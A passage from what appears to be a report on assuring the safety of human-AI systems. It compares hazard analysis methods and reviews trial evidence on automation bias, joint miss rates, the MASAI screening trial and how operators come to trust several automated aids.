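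Kopeikin tested it on a team of crewed and uncrewed aircraft and found causes of unsafe control that an earlier hazard analysis of the same system had missed. This is encouraging, but he was testing his own method, and a second analysis often finds something the first did not.

A separate extension, STPA-Coordination, also concerns decision-makers who depend on one another. In *Engineering Safe Human-Autonomy Teaming in Swarm Drone Simulator Applications*, Stensrud, Valaker and colleagues (2026) used it in a Norwegian certification programme with missions that involved several drones. They observed poor communication, uncertainty about roles and mismatches between the goals of the operators and the autonomous agents. These observations suggest that the problems such methods address occur in practice, but they do not show that analysts using another method would have missed them.

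### Choosing between the methods

The methods differ mainly in what an analyst must know at the start, which affects what the analyst can find. A fault tree requires an unwanted event and an idea of its causes. STPA can begin before there is a detailed design, while FRAM is most useful when there is already work to observe. The effort entries in the table are rough judgements.

| Method | Input | Output | Effort | Blind spots |
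|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fault trees | An unwanted event and knowledge of how parts fail | Combinations of causes, with probabilities if there are data | Moderate; grows with the level of detail | Hazards without a failure |
| HAZOP | A description of the design and its messages, with guide words | Deviations, causes, consequences and remedies | Many expert meetings | Designs that are dangerous when they work as intended; several deviations at once |
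| STPA | Losses, hazards and a control structure | Unsafe control actions, loss scenarios and safety requirements | High with a detailed diagram; lower with one box for each constituent | Combinations of actions, unless the analyst looks for them; closeness and shared resources |
| STPA-Teaming | The same, with details of who shares or transfers authority | Unsafe combinations of actions and their causes | Higher than STPA, though software does part of the listing | Effects that do not pass through a controller |
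| FRAM | An account of how people really do the work | Ways in which ordinary variations can combine | Much interviewing and observation | How often a combination occurs; work that staff do not mention |
| Digital twin | A working model and scenarios to run | The course of events in each scenario | High to build, low for each further run | Anything the model leaves out |

There is little evidence on whether analysts find more real hazards with one method than with another. Leveson and Thomas write that in every comparison with traditional methods, analysts who used STPA found all the scenarios that the others found and many more, in much less time and for much less money. But they wrote the STPA handbook and have an interest in the method's success, and they support the claim by referring readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops.

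A longer list of scenarios is also weak evidence by itself, since some of them may be impossible or trivial. Leveson and Thomas mention a better test, in which analysts examine a system without knowing that it has already had an accident. This is a fair way to compare methods because there is a real event to find. They say that in some of these cases only STPA led analysts to the cause, but their summary does not state how many such tests there were or how often STPA failed.

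The quarry project does not settle the question either. Its published STPA example deals with the remote takeover of a hauler, while the HAZOP worksheets cover messages and sensors across the site, so comparing the number of hazards in each is not useful. The team's experience does cast doubt on the claim that STPA always takes much less work, although they had the same difficulty with FMEA. They were also improving the methods as they went, so their results depend partly on their own skill and choices.

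A fairer comparison would give the same system to several independent teams of similar experience, without telling them its accident history. It would record the hours each team spent, the known accidents they anticipated and the false leads they produced. Until there is more such evidence, an assurer can reasonably combine methods that miss different hazards. At a quarry, the assurer could use STPA with one box for each machine, and check combinations of commands wherever two controllers can command the same hauler. The assurer could then ask the drivers and site operators what they do differently on a busy day.

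## How well people and AI perform together

Once an analyst has identified a hazard, such as an emergency call in which neither the AI nor the call handler recognises a cardiac arrest, an assurer needs to know how often it is likely to happen. The supplier can usually say how often the AI misses an arrest, and the ambulance service may know how often its handlers do. But the assurer can't work out from these two figures how often both will miss the same arrest, because that also depends on whether the AI and the handlers have trouble with the same calls, and on whether handlers work differently once they have an AI to help them.

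### When both miss the same cases

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked this out for breast screening. The computer aids of the time placed marks, called prompts, on suspicious areas of a mammogram (an X-ray image of the breast) to draw the reader's attention to them. The reader then decided whether to recall the woman for more tests.

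Consider only women who have cancer, and suppose that the reader always acts on a correct prompt. The pair then misses a cancer only if the machine gives no prompt and the reader also overlooks it. Some cancers are harder to see than others, so the calculation has to treat each type of case separately:

P(miss) = Σ *p*(*x*) *m*(*x*) *h*(*x*)

Here *p*(*x*) is the share of cancers of type *x*, *m*(*x*) is the machine's miss rate for that type, and *h*(*x*) is the reader's miss rate for that type when the machine flags nothing. Σ means the sum over all types. The figures in the table are invented.

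| | Easy cases | Hard cases | All cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cancers | 90% | 10% | 100% |
| Machine misses | 2% | 30% | 4.8% |
| Reader misses when the machine is silent | 5% | 40% | 8.5% |
| Both miss | 0.1% | 12% | 1.29% |

Anyone who simply multiplied the overall miss rates, 4.8% and 8.5%, would expect the pair to miss 0.41% of cancers, or 41 in 10,000. In fact it would miss 129, and 120 of them would be hard cases. The formula can also be written in a way that shows where the difference comes from:

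P(miss) = E[*m*] E[*h*] + Cov(*m*, *h*)

E[*m*] and E[*h*] are the two overall miss rates. Cov is the covariance of *m* and *h*, which is positive when the machine and the reader tend to miss the same types of case and zero when there is no such tendency. In the example, it adds 0.88 percentage points to the 0.41% obtained by multiplying the two overall rates.

The covariance can also be negative, so a machine that is less accurate on its own may work better with a reader. Suppose another machine misses 10% of the easy cancers but only 2% of the hard ones. Its overall miss rate is 9.2%, nearly twice that of the first machine, but with the same reader the pair would miss only 53 cancers in 10,000. A hospital that chose the machine with the better overall accuracy would therefore miss more cancers.

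The hospital cannot take *h* from its readers' past results either, because those results cover all cancers and *h* concerns only the ones that the machine misses. Readers may also search less carefully once they are used to prompts. Strigini and colleagues considered a procedure in which the reader studies the image before looking at the prompts, which should protect the first look from the machine's influence. However, the usual equipment does not force readers to work in that order, and they may stop doing so without noticing.

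If the supplier halves the first machine's miss rates to 1% and 15% and the readers stay as careful as before, the pair will miss about 65 cancers in 10,000 instead of 129. But if the readers come to rely on the better machine and miss twice as many of the cancers it doesn't flag, their miss rates rise to 10% and 80%, and the pair misses 129 again. The supplier could still truthfully report that its machine misses half as many cancers as before, although patients would be no safer.

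Doubling is only an assumption, and readers may adapt much less. Strigini and colleagues point out that fewer than 1% of screened women have cancer and that the machine misses few of those cancers. A reader may therefore see too few misses to notice that the machine has improved.

### When people dismiss a correct prompt

Readers do not always act on a correct prompt. They may look at the marked area and decide that it is harmless. If *d*(*x*) is the share of correct prompts that the reader dismisses, the fuller formula is:

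P(miss) = Σ *p*(*x*) [*m*(*x*) *h*(*x*) + (1 − *m*(*x*)) *d*(*x*)]

If readers dismiss 2% of the correct prompts on easy cancers and 20% of those on hard ones, they miss another 316 cancers in 10,000 with the first machine. Together with the 129 that nobody notices, that makes 445 missed cancers, compared with the 480 that the machine alone would fail to mark. Even a perfect machine would leave 380 missed, because readers would still dismiss some of its prompts. To get below 380, the hospital would have to change what readers do with the prompts.

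Strigini and colleagues give an example with figures they call realistic in size, though not taken from any product. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the machine has marked them and 18% when it has not, so its marks make little difference. For difficult cancers the figures are 40% and 90%. In ordinary use, where nine cancers in ten are easy, reader and machine together miss 18.9% of cancers. Making the machine fail a tenth as often on easy cancers reduces this only to 18.7%. The same improvement on difficult cancers reduces it to 17.1%.

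Designers who followed this advice would look for types of case in which readers do much better with a prompt than without one. But a large difference does not necessarily mean that the prompts help. A group labelled "difficult" may contain some cancers that both the machine and the reader find easily and others that both miss. Readers would then do better on the prompted cancers even if they ignored every prompt.

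These formulas also cover only missed cancers. A supplier can reduce *m* by making the machine mark more areas, but more of the marks will then be false, and readers may dismiss more of the correct ones. An assurer needs a second calculation for healthy women whom the pair recalls.

### Alerts that did not change the result

In their Copenhagen trial of the AI that listens to emergency calls, Blomberg and colleagues measured how often people dismiss correct alerts. From September 2018 to December 2019, whenever the AI flagged a possible cardiac arrest, a computer randomly showed the alert to the call handler or suppressed it. The researchers later used the Danish cardiac arrest register to check which calls had involved a real arrest. They excluded the false alarms and some other calls, such as those in which somebody had already started resuscitation, which left 654 calls.

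Handlers who saw the alert recognised 296 of 318 arrests (93.1%), while those who did not see it recognised 304 of 336 (90.5%). Chance could easily produce a difference this large (*P* = 0.15). Handlers in both groups took about 1.7 minutes to recognise an arrest, roughly 20 seconds longer than the AI.

In the formula, *d* was about 7%, because handlers failed to recognise 22 of the 318 arrests despite a correct alert. They had some reason to be sceptical, since more than 80% of the alerts in the trial were false. If handlers had obeyed every alert in both groups, they would have recognised 54 more arrests, but the service would also have sent 1,519 more ambulances with lights and sirens, about 28 for each additional arrest recognised.

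The alerts may have had a benefit too small for the trial to detect. The researchers had planned the trial to detect an improvement of ten percentage points, but handlers already recognised 90.5% of these arrests without help, so even perfect use of the alerts could have added only 9.5 percentage points. The same handlers also took calls in both groups and may have learned from the alerts they saw.

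A more serious limitation for an assurer is that the trial included only calls in which the AI raised an alert. It therefore gives no estimate of *h*, the handlers' miss rate when the AI is silent. The handlers also had good reason not to treat silence as reassurance, because they could not tell whether the AI had found nothing, the trial had suppressed an alert or the AI was not running. The AI processed only three-quarters of the calls because the servers were too small. Handlers at an ambulance service with adequate servers and no suppressed alerts might rely on silence much more.

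The AI and the handlers may also have trouble with the same calls. Handlers recognised more than nine in ten of the arrests in the trial, all of which the AI had detected, but only 77.5% of all the arrests in the calls that the AI processed. The excluded calls may explain part of the gap, but a positive covariance would also produce one. To find out, the service could switch the whole AI on or off at random for different shifts and count every arrest, including those that the AI misses.

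### When the advice is wrong

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites evidence that automation bias leads people to miss problems that older automated systems fail to flag and to follow those systems' wrong advice. It also cites evidence of the bias in medical diagnosis with AI. The size of the bias seems to depend on the task, the interface and how accountable people are for their decisions. Following wrong advice is easier to study than missing unflagged problems, because researchers can plant wrong advice.

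In the simulation reported in *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, radiologists in training assessed breast images using risk estimates from a language model. Half of the estimates were deliberately wrong. The trainees chose the right next step for the patient in 84.0% of 150 assessments with correct estimates and 67.3% of 150 with wrong ones. Those early in their training did significantly worse with wrong estimates, while the more advanced trainees did about as well with either.

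The AI in the experiment was wrong half the time, which is rare for real AI, so these percentages don't estimate how the trainees would perform in a clinic. If the AI were wrong in 5% of cases, the same two rates would give an overall accuracy of about 83%, compared with 76% in the experiment. Even this may be too optimistic, because doctors who find that an AI is right 19 times out of 20 may check it less carefully than those who often see it make mistakes.

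The number of errors the AI corrects also matters. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes an experiment in which pathologists judged whether tumour cells made up more than 25% of a tissue sample. They changed their judgement to agree with the AI in only 67 of 560 assessments, abandoning a correct judgement in 38 and correcting a wrong one in 29. Time pressure did not make harmful changes more common, although it seemed to make the resulting errors larger. The study's sample was small and the analysis only descriptive.

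A larger trial had almost the opposite result. *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026) compares pathologists' diagnoses with and without AI. In 5,264 readings with AI, they corrected an error 477 times and replaced a correct diagnosis with a wrong one only 32 times. In 12 of those 32 cases, they had adopted a wrong answer from the AI. By these figures, automation bias was a minor problem.

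The AI was wrong in 120 readings. In 93 of them, the pathologist's final diagnosis matched the AI's wrong answer, but in 81 of those 93 the pathologist had also been wrong without AI. So the AI rarely misled the pathologists, but they corrected at most 27 of its 120 errors. By subtraction, they were wrong without AI in about 17% of all readings, but in at least two-thirds of those where the AI was wrong. This is the positive covariance in the formula, measured in a hospital task. A safety case based on the assumption that pathologists would catch the AI's errors at their usual rate would greatly overestimate the protection they gave.

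The same figures show that the pathologists often rejected good advice. They were still wrong in about 460 of the readings with AI, and the AI's answer was correct in at least 340 of these. They would have made fewer errors by accepting all of the AI's answers. But the AI's developers ran the trial. Also, an AI that is right in 98% of one set of cases may do much worse on samples from another laboratory, where an independent check would be more valuable.

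One way to reduce the effect of wrong advice is to let the AI abstain when it is uncertain. In one experiment with clinicians, this method reduced the negative effects of automation bias overall but increased false negatives (*Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, 2025).

Average results can also hide opposite effects on different people. *How to Discriminate between Computer-Aided and Computer-Hindered Decisions* (Povyakalo, Alberdi and Strigini, 2013) reanalysed a study in which 50 readers interpreted 180 mammograms with and without computer prompts. The prompts helped the weaker readers and hindered the stronger ones. An aid that improved average performance in a trial could therefore worsen performance at a hospital where most readers are experts.

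### Does the pair do better than either alone?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined the results of 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. The experiments were published between January 2020 and June 2023. In October 2026, they repeated the analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to search for the studies and extract the data with little human involvement.

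The table gives each effect in standard deviations, so 0.5 means the average result was better by half the typical spread of results. One experiment can contribute several effects.

| | 2024 analysis | 2026 analysis |
|---|---|---|
| AI studied | Mostly not generative | Generative only |
| Evidence | 370 effects from 106 experiments | 1,955 effects from 420 papers |
| People with AI, against people alone | +0.64 | +0.53 |
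| People with AI, against the better of the two alone | −0.23 | −0.35 |

In both analyses, people did better with AI than without it, but on average the combination did worse than the better of the two alone. The two analyses share few studies, which makes their agreement more convincing. The newer one estimates this loss at −0.35, but only 171 of its 1,955 effects come from experiments that also measured the AI alone, so the estimate is less certain than the size of the collection suggests. The researchers also checked only 30 papers by hand at each stage. When they left out the most unusual experiments, a smaller loss of −0.20 remained.

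These averages cover very different results. In the 2024 analysis, the pair did better than either partner when people were better than the AI at the task (+0.46), and worse than the AI alone when the AI was better (−0.54). In more than 95% of the systems, a person received the AI's advice and made the final decision. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging whether to trust their own opinion or the AI's.

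They illustrate this with an experiment in which the procedure and the AI's accuracy were the same across several tasks. When identifying birds in photographs, people were right 81% of the time and the AI 73%, but together they were right 90% of the time. When spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time and the AI 73%. Together they were right 69% of the time, which was worse than the AI alone.

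A rough calculation suggests that the difference was not due to a lack of useful information. If people and the AI made errors independently, both would be wrong on about 5% of the birds and 12% of the reviews, and someone who always knew which to believe would be wrong only in those cases. The actual combined error rates were 10% and 31%. People made good use of the AI on the birds, but on the reviews they apparently could not tell which of its answers to reject.

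A human reviewer may not be an effective safeguard against an AI that performs better than the reviewer, because the reviewer may overrule more of the AI's correct outputs than its incorrect ones. There can still be good reasons to keep a person in charge, such as a legal duty or factors that the experiments did not measure. But a safety case should count the reviewer as reducing risk only if evidence from the reviewer and the AI working together supports this.

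How people and AI divide the work may matter as much as which of them is better at the task. In these experiments, the person and the AI usually each make the whole decision, and the person then chooses the final answer. Only three experiments in the 2024 analysis assigned them separate parts of the task in advance, too few to show a clear benefit. In the 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found better results where people and AI divided the work. They treat this as a hypothesis, because those experiments may have differed in other ways and the analysis did not correct for the many comparisons it made. Explanations from the AI made no significant difference in the 2024 analysis, but in the newer studies people gained more when the AI gave an explanation.

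### The MASAI trial

The MASAI trial in Sweden tested a planned division of work between radiologists and AI on a large scale. Two radiologists normally read every screening mammogram there. In the trial, an AI marked suspicious findings and gave each mammogram a risk score, which determined whether one or two radiologists read it. According to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, this reduced the radiologists' reading work by 44%.

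A weakness of this arrangement is that if the AI gives a low score to a cancer, only one radiologist will have a chance to find it. The researchers therefore needed to count the cancers that the whole arrangement missed. Their main measure was interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear result and before the next screening, or within two years of the last screening.

Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026), in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, report the final results for almost 106,000 women, whom the trial randomly assigned to AI-supported or standard reading. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 with standard reading. Screening found 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without, a statistically significant improvement. It correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women in both groups.

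The researchers decided beforehand that the new arrangement would count as no worse if they could rule out an increase of more than 20% in interval cancers. Their best estimate was a 12% reduction, but the data were compatible with anything from a 35% reduction to an 18% increase. The trial therefore met its target, but it did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. There were 82 interval cancers under the new arrangement and 93 under the old one, so Lund University's headline, "Fewer missed cancer cases", is true of the women in the trial, but the difference could be due to chance.

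*Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a review, gives MASAI's detection rates as 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without. Interval cancers fell by only about 0.2 per 1,000, so many of the 1.4 additional cancers found per 1,000 would probably not have caused symptoms before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, or it may lead to treatment that some women never needed, and two years is too short to tell.

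The trial is especially useful to an assurer because it compared two complete ways of working. Its results would therefore reflect any complacency among the radiologists, and any tendency of the AI and the radiologists to miss the same cancers, without anyone having to estimate these effects separately. The result applies to this AI in a Swedish programme that began with two readers. A clinic with one reader might not be able to reduce its reading work in the same way.

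MASAI did not test the AI alone, so it cannot show what the radiologists added. Another Swedish trial, ScreenTrustCAD, gives some indication. According to *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, one radiologist with AI found 4% more cancers than two radiologists, while the AI alone found 2% fewer. The uncertainty ranges overlap, and both arrangements were judged no worse than two radiologists at finding cancer. The review advises against averaging such trials, because each compared a different arrangement with a different baseline.

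### Choosing the comparison

The evidence an assurer needs depends on the decision that somebody has to make:

| Decision | Useful comparison | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Should we introduce the AI? | People with AI against the present arrangement | MASAI |
| Should a person still make the decision? | People with AI against AI alone | The lung pathology trial, for accuracy only |
| Is the risk acceptable? | People with AI against a limit on harm | At most ten mishandled emergency calls in ten thousand |

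Many safety arguments for AI use the first comparison to claim that the new arrangement is no worse than the old one. These arguments concern marginal risk, the risk that the AI adds to what people already face. Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, explain that such arguments are common because many tasks have no agreed right answer to test against, and because the human or automated system that the AI would replace was never formally certified. They regard the arguments as weaker than a deduction from verified requirements, because the arguments depend on statistical inference and on the quality of the comparison.

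One of their examples is an AI system that a government uses to evaluate tenders, the bids that firms submit for public contracts. Suppose a department has two officials evaluate each tender and wants to replace one of them with AI. It tests both arrangements on 200 invented tenders with known right answers. The two officials get ten wrong, and the official with AI gets eight wrong.

The department could say that it had found no sign of a deterioration, but the test was too small to rule one out. With so few errors, the official with AI might in fact be wrong about three percentage points more often than the two officials, and detecting rare but serious errors would take a much larger test. The result also depends on the invented tenders. If their author did not think to include a bid in an unusual format, the test does not show how either arrangement would handle one.

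The total also doesn't show who is affected by the errors. The officials' ten mistakes might be scattered across bidders, while all eight mistakes made with AI might concern bids from small firms. The overall figure would be better, but small firms would have good reason to object. The department should therefore compare the kinds of error as well as the number.

Another difference appears when many departments adopt the same AI. Two officials in one office may make the same mistake because they trained together, but officials in fifty offices are unlikely to make it on the same day. A single AI model used in all fifty could, and a test in one department would not show this. The test also would not show that the department, like the hospital that cut its evening staff, cannot easily return to its old way of working once the spare officials have left.

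Even a convincing result doesn't show that the old arrangement was good enough. If call handlers miss a quarter of cardiac arrests, an AI arrangement that also misses a quarter will pass the test. Harm can also increase over repeated comparisons. If each new arrangement may be up to 20% worse than the one it replaces, three replacements in a row could increase the rate of harm by 73% without any of them failing the test. An assurer can prevent this by comparing each new arrangement with the original one, or by also setting an absolute limit on the rate of harm.

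Comparing an AI with present practice is still valuable. Refusing an AI because it makes mistakes does not protect anyone if the people it would help make more mistakes. Delay can also do harm when radiologists are scarce and patients are waiting. A well-designed trial of present practice and of work with the AI includes the effects of workload, habit and misplaced trust, which a separate test of the AI leaves out. The trial supports a claim about those two arrangements where and when it took place, and the safety case should state the claim in those terms.

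## Trust and reliance when people work with several automated aids

Many operators use several automated aids at once. An ambulance call handler might have an AI that listens for signs of cardiac arrest, software that suggests a priority and a map that locates the caller, each from a different supplier. If the map shows several callers in the wrong street, the handler may start to doubt the cardiac arrest alerts too, although that AI has not changed. The supplier's evidence about the AI would still be correct, but patients would benefit less than a trial of the AI on its own had suggested.

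Operators with more aids see more errors. Suppose an operator uses each aid once an hour, and each is wrong once in a hundred uses. With one aid, the operator sees an error about every 100 hours. With eight, it happens about every 12.5 hours, and each time the operator has to work out which aid was wrong.

### What operators say and what they do

An aid is trustworthy if somebody can show that it does what people need from it. Trust is the user's attitude towards the aid (Szajnfarber, 2024, *Trust and Trustworthiness in AI-Enabled Systems*), and reliance is what the user does with its output. The three can differ; for example, a handler who distrusts an alert may obey it anyway because a supervisor audits every override.

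People's reliance on an aid is calibrated when they follow its correct outputs and override its wrong ones. Nobody does this perfectly, so an assurer needs to know both the share of correct outputs that people follow and the share of wrong outputs that they override. The table shows two invented teams that each receive 1,000 outputs from the same AI, of which 900 are correct. It assumes that an override always corrects a wrong output and always makes a correct output wrong.

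| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct outputs followed | 880 of 900 | 810 of 900 |
| Wrong outputs overridden | 80 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Overall override rate | 10% | 10% |
| Errors that remain | 40 | 180 |

Without either team, the AI would have made 100 errors. Both teams override one output in ten, which matches the AI's error rate, but Team A removes more than half of the errors while Team B adds 80. Team B could have produced the same figures by overriding outputs at random.

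Calibration therefore requires people to know when an aid is likely to fail as well as how often. *Survey of Human Models for Verification of Human-Machine Systems* (2023) describes an early computer model of trust that treats inappropriate trust as a failure to understand the conditions in which an aid does well or badly. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) lists two qualities of trust besides calibration. Resolution is how much trust changes when the aid's abilities change. Specificity, which matters most to an operator with several aids, is how much trust depends on the particular aid or situation.

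*Maximal benefits and possible detrimental effects of binary decision aids* (2020) mathematically analyzes aids that give a yes-or-no signal. It concludes that people who trust a weak aid too much may do worse than they would alone, while people who trust a strong aid too little do worse than the aid would alone.

### Why a questionnaire is weak evidence

Engineers measure trustworthiness by testing the aid. Researchers usually measure trust by asking people, for example, to rate their belief in an aid's accuracy from 0 to 100. To measure reliance, researchers have to record what people do, including whether they act on an alert, check it, override it or switch the aid off. It also helps to record people's own answers before they see the aid's output, since a person who agrees with the aid may have reached the same answer without it.

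A questionnaire is cheap and can reveal why people dislike an aid, but their answers may not match their behaviour. *I can assure you [...] that it's going to be all right* (2017), a review, describes an experiment in which pilots flew with imperfect data and an imperfect system for highlighting it. The systems' reliability affected the flight results but had no measurable effect on how much the pilots said they trusted them. An assurer who collected only questionnaires would have missed the effect of reliability on the flights.

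Another problem is that most measures of trust are subjective and do not track changes as they happen, as Zhou, Yin and colleagues observe in *Development of a Real-Time Trust/Distrust Metric Using Interactive Hybrid Cognitive Task Analysis*. An operator who ignores an aid for ten minutes after a false alarm and then trusts it again may give it a good score at the end of the shift.

A safety case makes claims about harm, and harm depends on what people do. An average operator rating of 80 out of 100 for the AI is compatible with the results of either Team A or Team B, so the rating alone doesn't show what operators do.

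### One bad aid among good ones

People who use several aids can judge each on its own record, which researchers call component-specific trust. They can also show system-wide trust, treating the aids as a unit so that a failure in one changes their trust in the others.

*System-wide versus component-specific trust using multiple aids* (David Keller and Stephen Rice, 2009) tested whether people trust each aid separately or trust the aids as a single system. *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?* (Rice, Winter and colleagues, 2016) describes the design. Participants flew a simulated drone while checking two gauges for faults, and each gauge had an automated aid whose advice they could accept or ignore. The aids were right 100%, 85% or 75% of the time, depending on the condition. An unreliable aid lowered participants' trust in the reliable one beside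 it. *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice) describes an experiment of this kind with 36 participants, who also had to keep up with a tracking task.

With two gauges, one unreliable aid is half the system, so it is understandable that people distrust the whole. Rice and colleagues report that distrust still spread in later experiments with four and then eight gauges, where only one aid was unreliable. In the eight-gauge experiment, false alarms spread distrust more than missed faults did. This is a concern for emergency calls, where most cardiac arrest alerts are false.

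Even a small loss of reliance can matter. Suppose an operator acts on 95 of every 100 correct warnings from a good aid, and a faulty aid beside it reduces this to 85. The operator now ignores three times as many correct warnings, 15 instead of 5, although the good aid still works as its supplier promised. In a system of systems, a faulty product can therefore weaken the evidence for a good product that belongs to another owner.

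Designers have tried to stop one unreliable aid from affecting people's trust in the others by making the differences between aids more obvious. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022), in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*, review two attempts, neither of which prevented it. In one, researchers gave participants feedback on the performance of every aid, and in the other they gave drones different colours, sizes and wing shapes.

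#### When distrust of the whole is reasonable

Rice and colleagues also ran two online surveys. In one, 94 people imagined a flight, and those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake had less trust in other devices, such as the autopilot and the landing gear. In the other, 120 people imagined a rental car, and those who read about a faulty fuel warning light had less trust in other devices, such as the brakes. Of the personal characteristics they examined, including age, income and knowledge of automation, only negative feelings about failed devices predicted how far trust fell.

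The effect, which Rice and colleagues call robust, may reflect sound reasoning by the participants. They knew nothing about the other devices, and a false deployment of the masks is some evidence that the airline maintains its aircraft badly. Aids can also share a sensor, a network or a supplier. If a hospital's scan-reading tool and its letter-writing tool run on the same AI model, an error in one may be a good reason to check the other.

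Operators' trust in each aid should therefore reflect how the aids are actually connected. Lopez and colleagues mention a processing plant that is safe only if every subsystem works. If one subsystem fails, the plant's operators should stop relying on all of them. Operators can judge when one aid's failure should reduce their trust in the others only if someone tells them what the aids have in common. In a system of systems, this may require several owners to disclose what their products depend on.

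#### Experiments that found something else

The earliest experiments suggested that people judge each aid separately. In the 1990s, John Lee and Neville Moray had participants run a simulated pasteurisation plant with three subsystems, one of which sometimes failed. According to Lopez and colleagues, trust in one subsystem could change without affecting trust in the others.

Lopez and colleagues then tested 82 students on a simulated smart home. The students could set the lights in four rooms themselves or have voice assistants do it. All the assistants worked perfectly at first, but the one in the living room later began to fail 40% of the time. Half the students heard a single voice for the whole house, and half heard a different voice for each room.

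Among students who heard one voice, average trust in the living-room assistant fell from 47 to 21 out of 100. Their trust in the other three rooms rose from about 46 to about 65, although nothing had changed there. Lopez and colleagues count this as system-wide trust because one room affected the others, but the rise is the opposite of the loss that Keller and Rice found. Perhaps the perfect assistants seemed more trustworthy in comparison with a bad one. Among students who heard four voices, trust fell only for the living room.

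The number of voices made no significant difference to how often students used the assistants. Their behaviour therefore does not support the claim that separate voices improve reliance, though a designer might conclude this from the questionnaire alone. The task was also easy and had no time limit, so the students could experiment without risk.

An experiment with professional pilots found no spread of distrust either. Dolan (2024), in *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, reports the work, by Joseph Lyons of the US Air Force Research Laboratory and his colleagues. Thirteen experienced fighter pilots each flew six scenarios in a realistic simulator, monitoring four drones and choosing one for a strike. One drone made errors in four of the scenarios. The pilots did not significantly reduce their trust in the reliable drones, and giving the drones different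 names and abilities made no difference. The unreliable drones increased the pilots' workload. Thirteen pilots are too few to rule out a moderate effect, and Lyons asked for the experiment to be repeated.

Swarms may be different, because their members coordinate closely and an operator deals with them as a group. *The Effect of Asset Degradation on Trust in Swarms* (Capiola, Hamdan and colleagues, including Lyons, 2024) reports an online study in which people were less willing to rely on a swarm when more of its members had degraded, even after controlling for the swarm's performance. The study measured what people intended to do, which may differ from what operators would do on a mission.

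These results don't support a general rule. Lopez and colleagues suggest that people under time pressure may be more likely to judge the aids together, and that experience may help them judge each aid separately. Lee and Moray's participants had several sessions, whereas most later experiments lasted about an hour. An assurer should not assume that staff will judge each aid separately, and should observe them working with all their usual aids, including a faulty one.

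### AI that does several jobs, and AI in a team

One general AI model can now do the work of several aids. In *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) tested how people judge such a system. Their 240 participants used a simulated AI to check grammar, plan travel and answer questions about images. Its accuracy was fixed for each task but differed between tasks.

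Participants carried their opinion of the AI from one task to the next. If two people's estimates of its accuracy differed by 20 percentage points after the grammar task, their estimates typically differed by 6 to 8 points at the start of the next task, before they had seen any results. Participants also changed their estimates by only about half as much as the evidence justified. If ten results should have lowered an estimate from 90% to 70%, it would have fallen only to about 80%. Whether participants accepted the AI's answers depended mainly on their beliefs about the AI, so someone impressed by its work on the grammar task might accept too many of its travel plans. Because the AI was simulated and the tasks had no serious consequences, it is uncertain how large these effects would be in real workplaces.

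When a person and an AI work together, the person may take the blame for errors. *Evaluative Dynamics of AI Integration and Expert Performance under Epistemic Dependence* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants judged a technician who worked with AI. The technician's errors lowered trust in the technician but had no measurable effect on trust in the AI, and evidence of an effect on trust in the team was weak. The researchers did not directly test whether the technician lost more trust than the AI. If the pattern holds when the AI contributed to the error, complaints about staff could hide a fault in an aid.

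People can also distrust an AI they have never used. Duan and colleagues set up pairs of linked teams, with two people and one AI in each team, to fly simulated reconnaissance missions. Distrust of an AI teammate spread more easily than trust did, and between teams it spread largely by word of mouth. The experiment had only 40 participants, but distrust could spread in a similar way at a site where crews from several firms eat lunch together. Logs of each operator's own experience with an aid would then not show why a crew had stopped using it.

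### What each organisation needs to know

Operators, owners of neighbouring systems and regulators may all depend on a part they do not control, but they need different information about it. Suppose one firm's excavator stops automatically when it detects a person, and another firm's driverless haulers work beside it. The table shows what each party would need to know about the detector.

| Who depends on the detector | What they need to know | When |
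|---|---|---|
| The excavator's operator | Whether it is working, what the machine will do next and how to stop it | During the shift |
| The haulers' owner | The dust, light and distance in which it works, what happens when it fails, and any planned change | Before the machines share the site, and before each update |
| The regulator | Who answers for the claim, what evidence supports it, who checked that evidence, and what incidents have occurred | At approval, and after an incident or a major change |

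The owners can write some of this into a contract, but the operator needs a live display to know that dust has just covered the sensor. The regulator needs separate evidence of how often the detector fails, because the display does not provide it.

Szajnfarber describes what usually persuades people to trust an AI. Developers want to inspect the algorithm. A specialist such as a radiologist wants the AI to agree with them often enough, and a passenger in a driverless car wants a reputable body to have certified it and no recent news of crashes. These are imperfect grounds for relying on another organisation's component. Developers who inspect the algorithm may learn little about how it behaves on a particular site. A radiologist and an AI may agree because they make the same mistakes, and a short record without crashes is weak evidence about rare ones. When an AI does something that nobody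 did before, such as coordinating a hundred machines, there may be no familiar answer to compare with its output.

Organisations have little research to guide them here. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) criticises the lack of studies on how organisational and social factors affect trust in AI. It also objects to studying trust only as a cause of reliance in risky situations, because trust develops over many interactions and affects wider outcomes such as cooperation.

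### What transparency and explanations can do

An operator working with an aid can use information about its intent (what it is about to do, such as a hauler's planned route), its status (whether it is working normally) and its limits (the conditions in which it is unreliable). Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, identify poor access to such information as a barrier to operators' trust.

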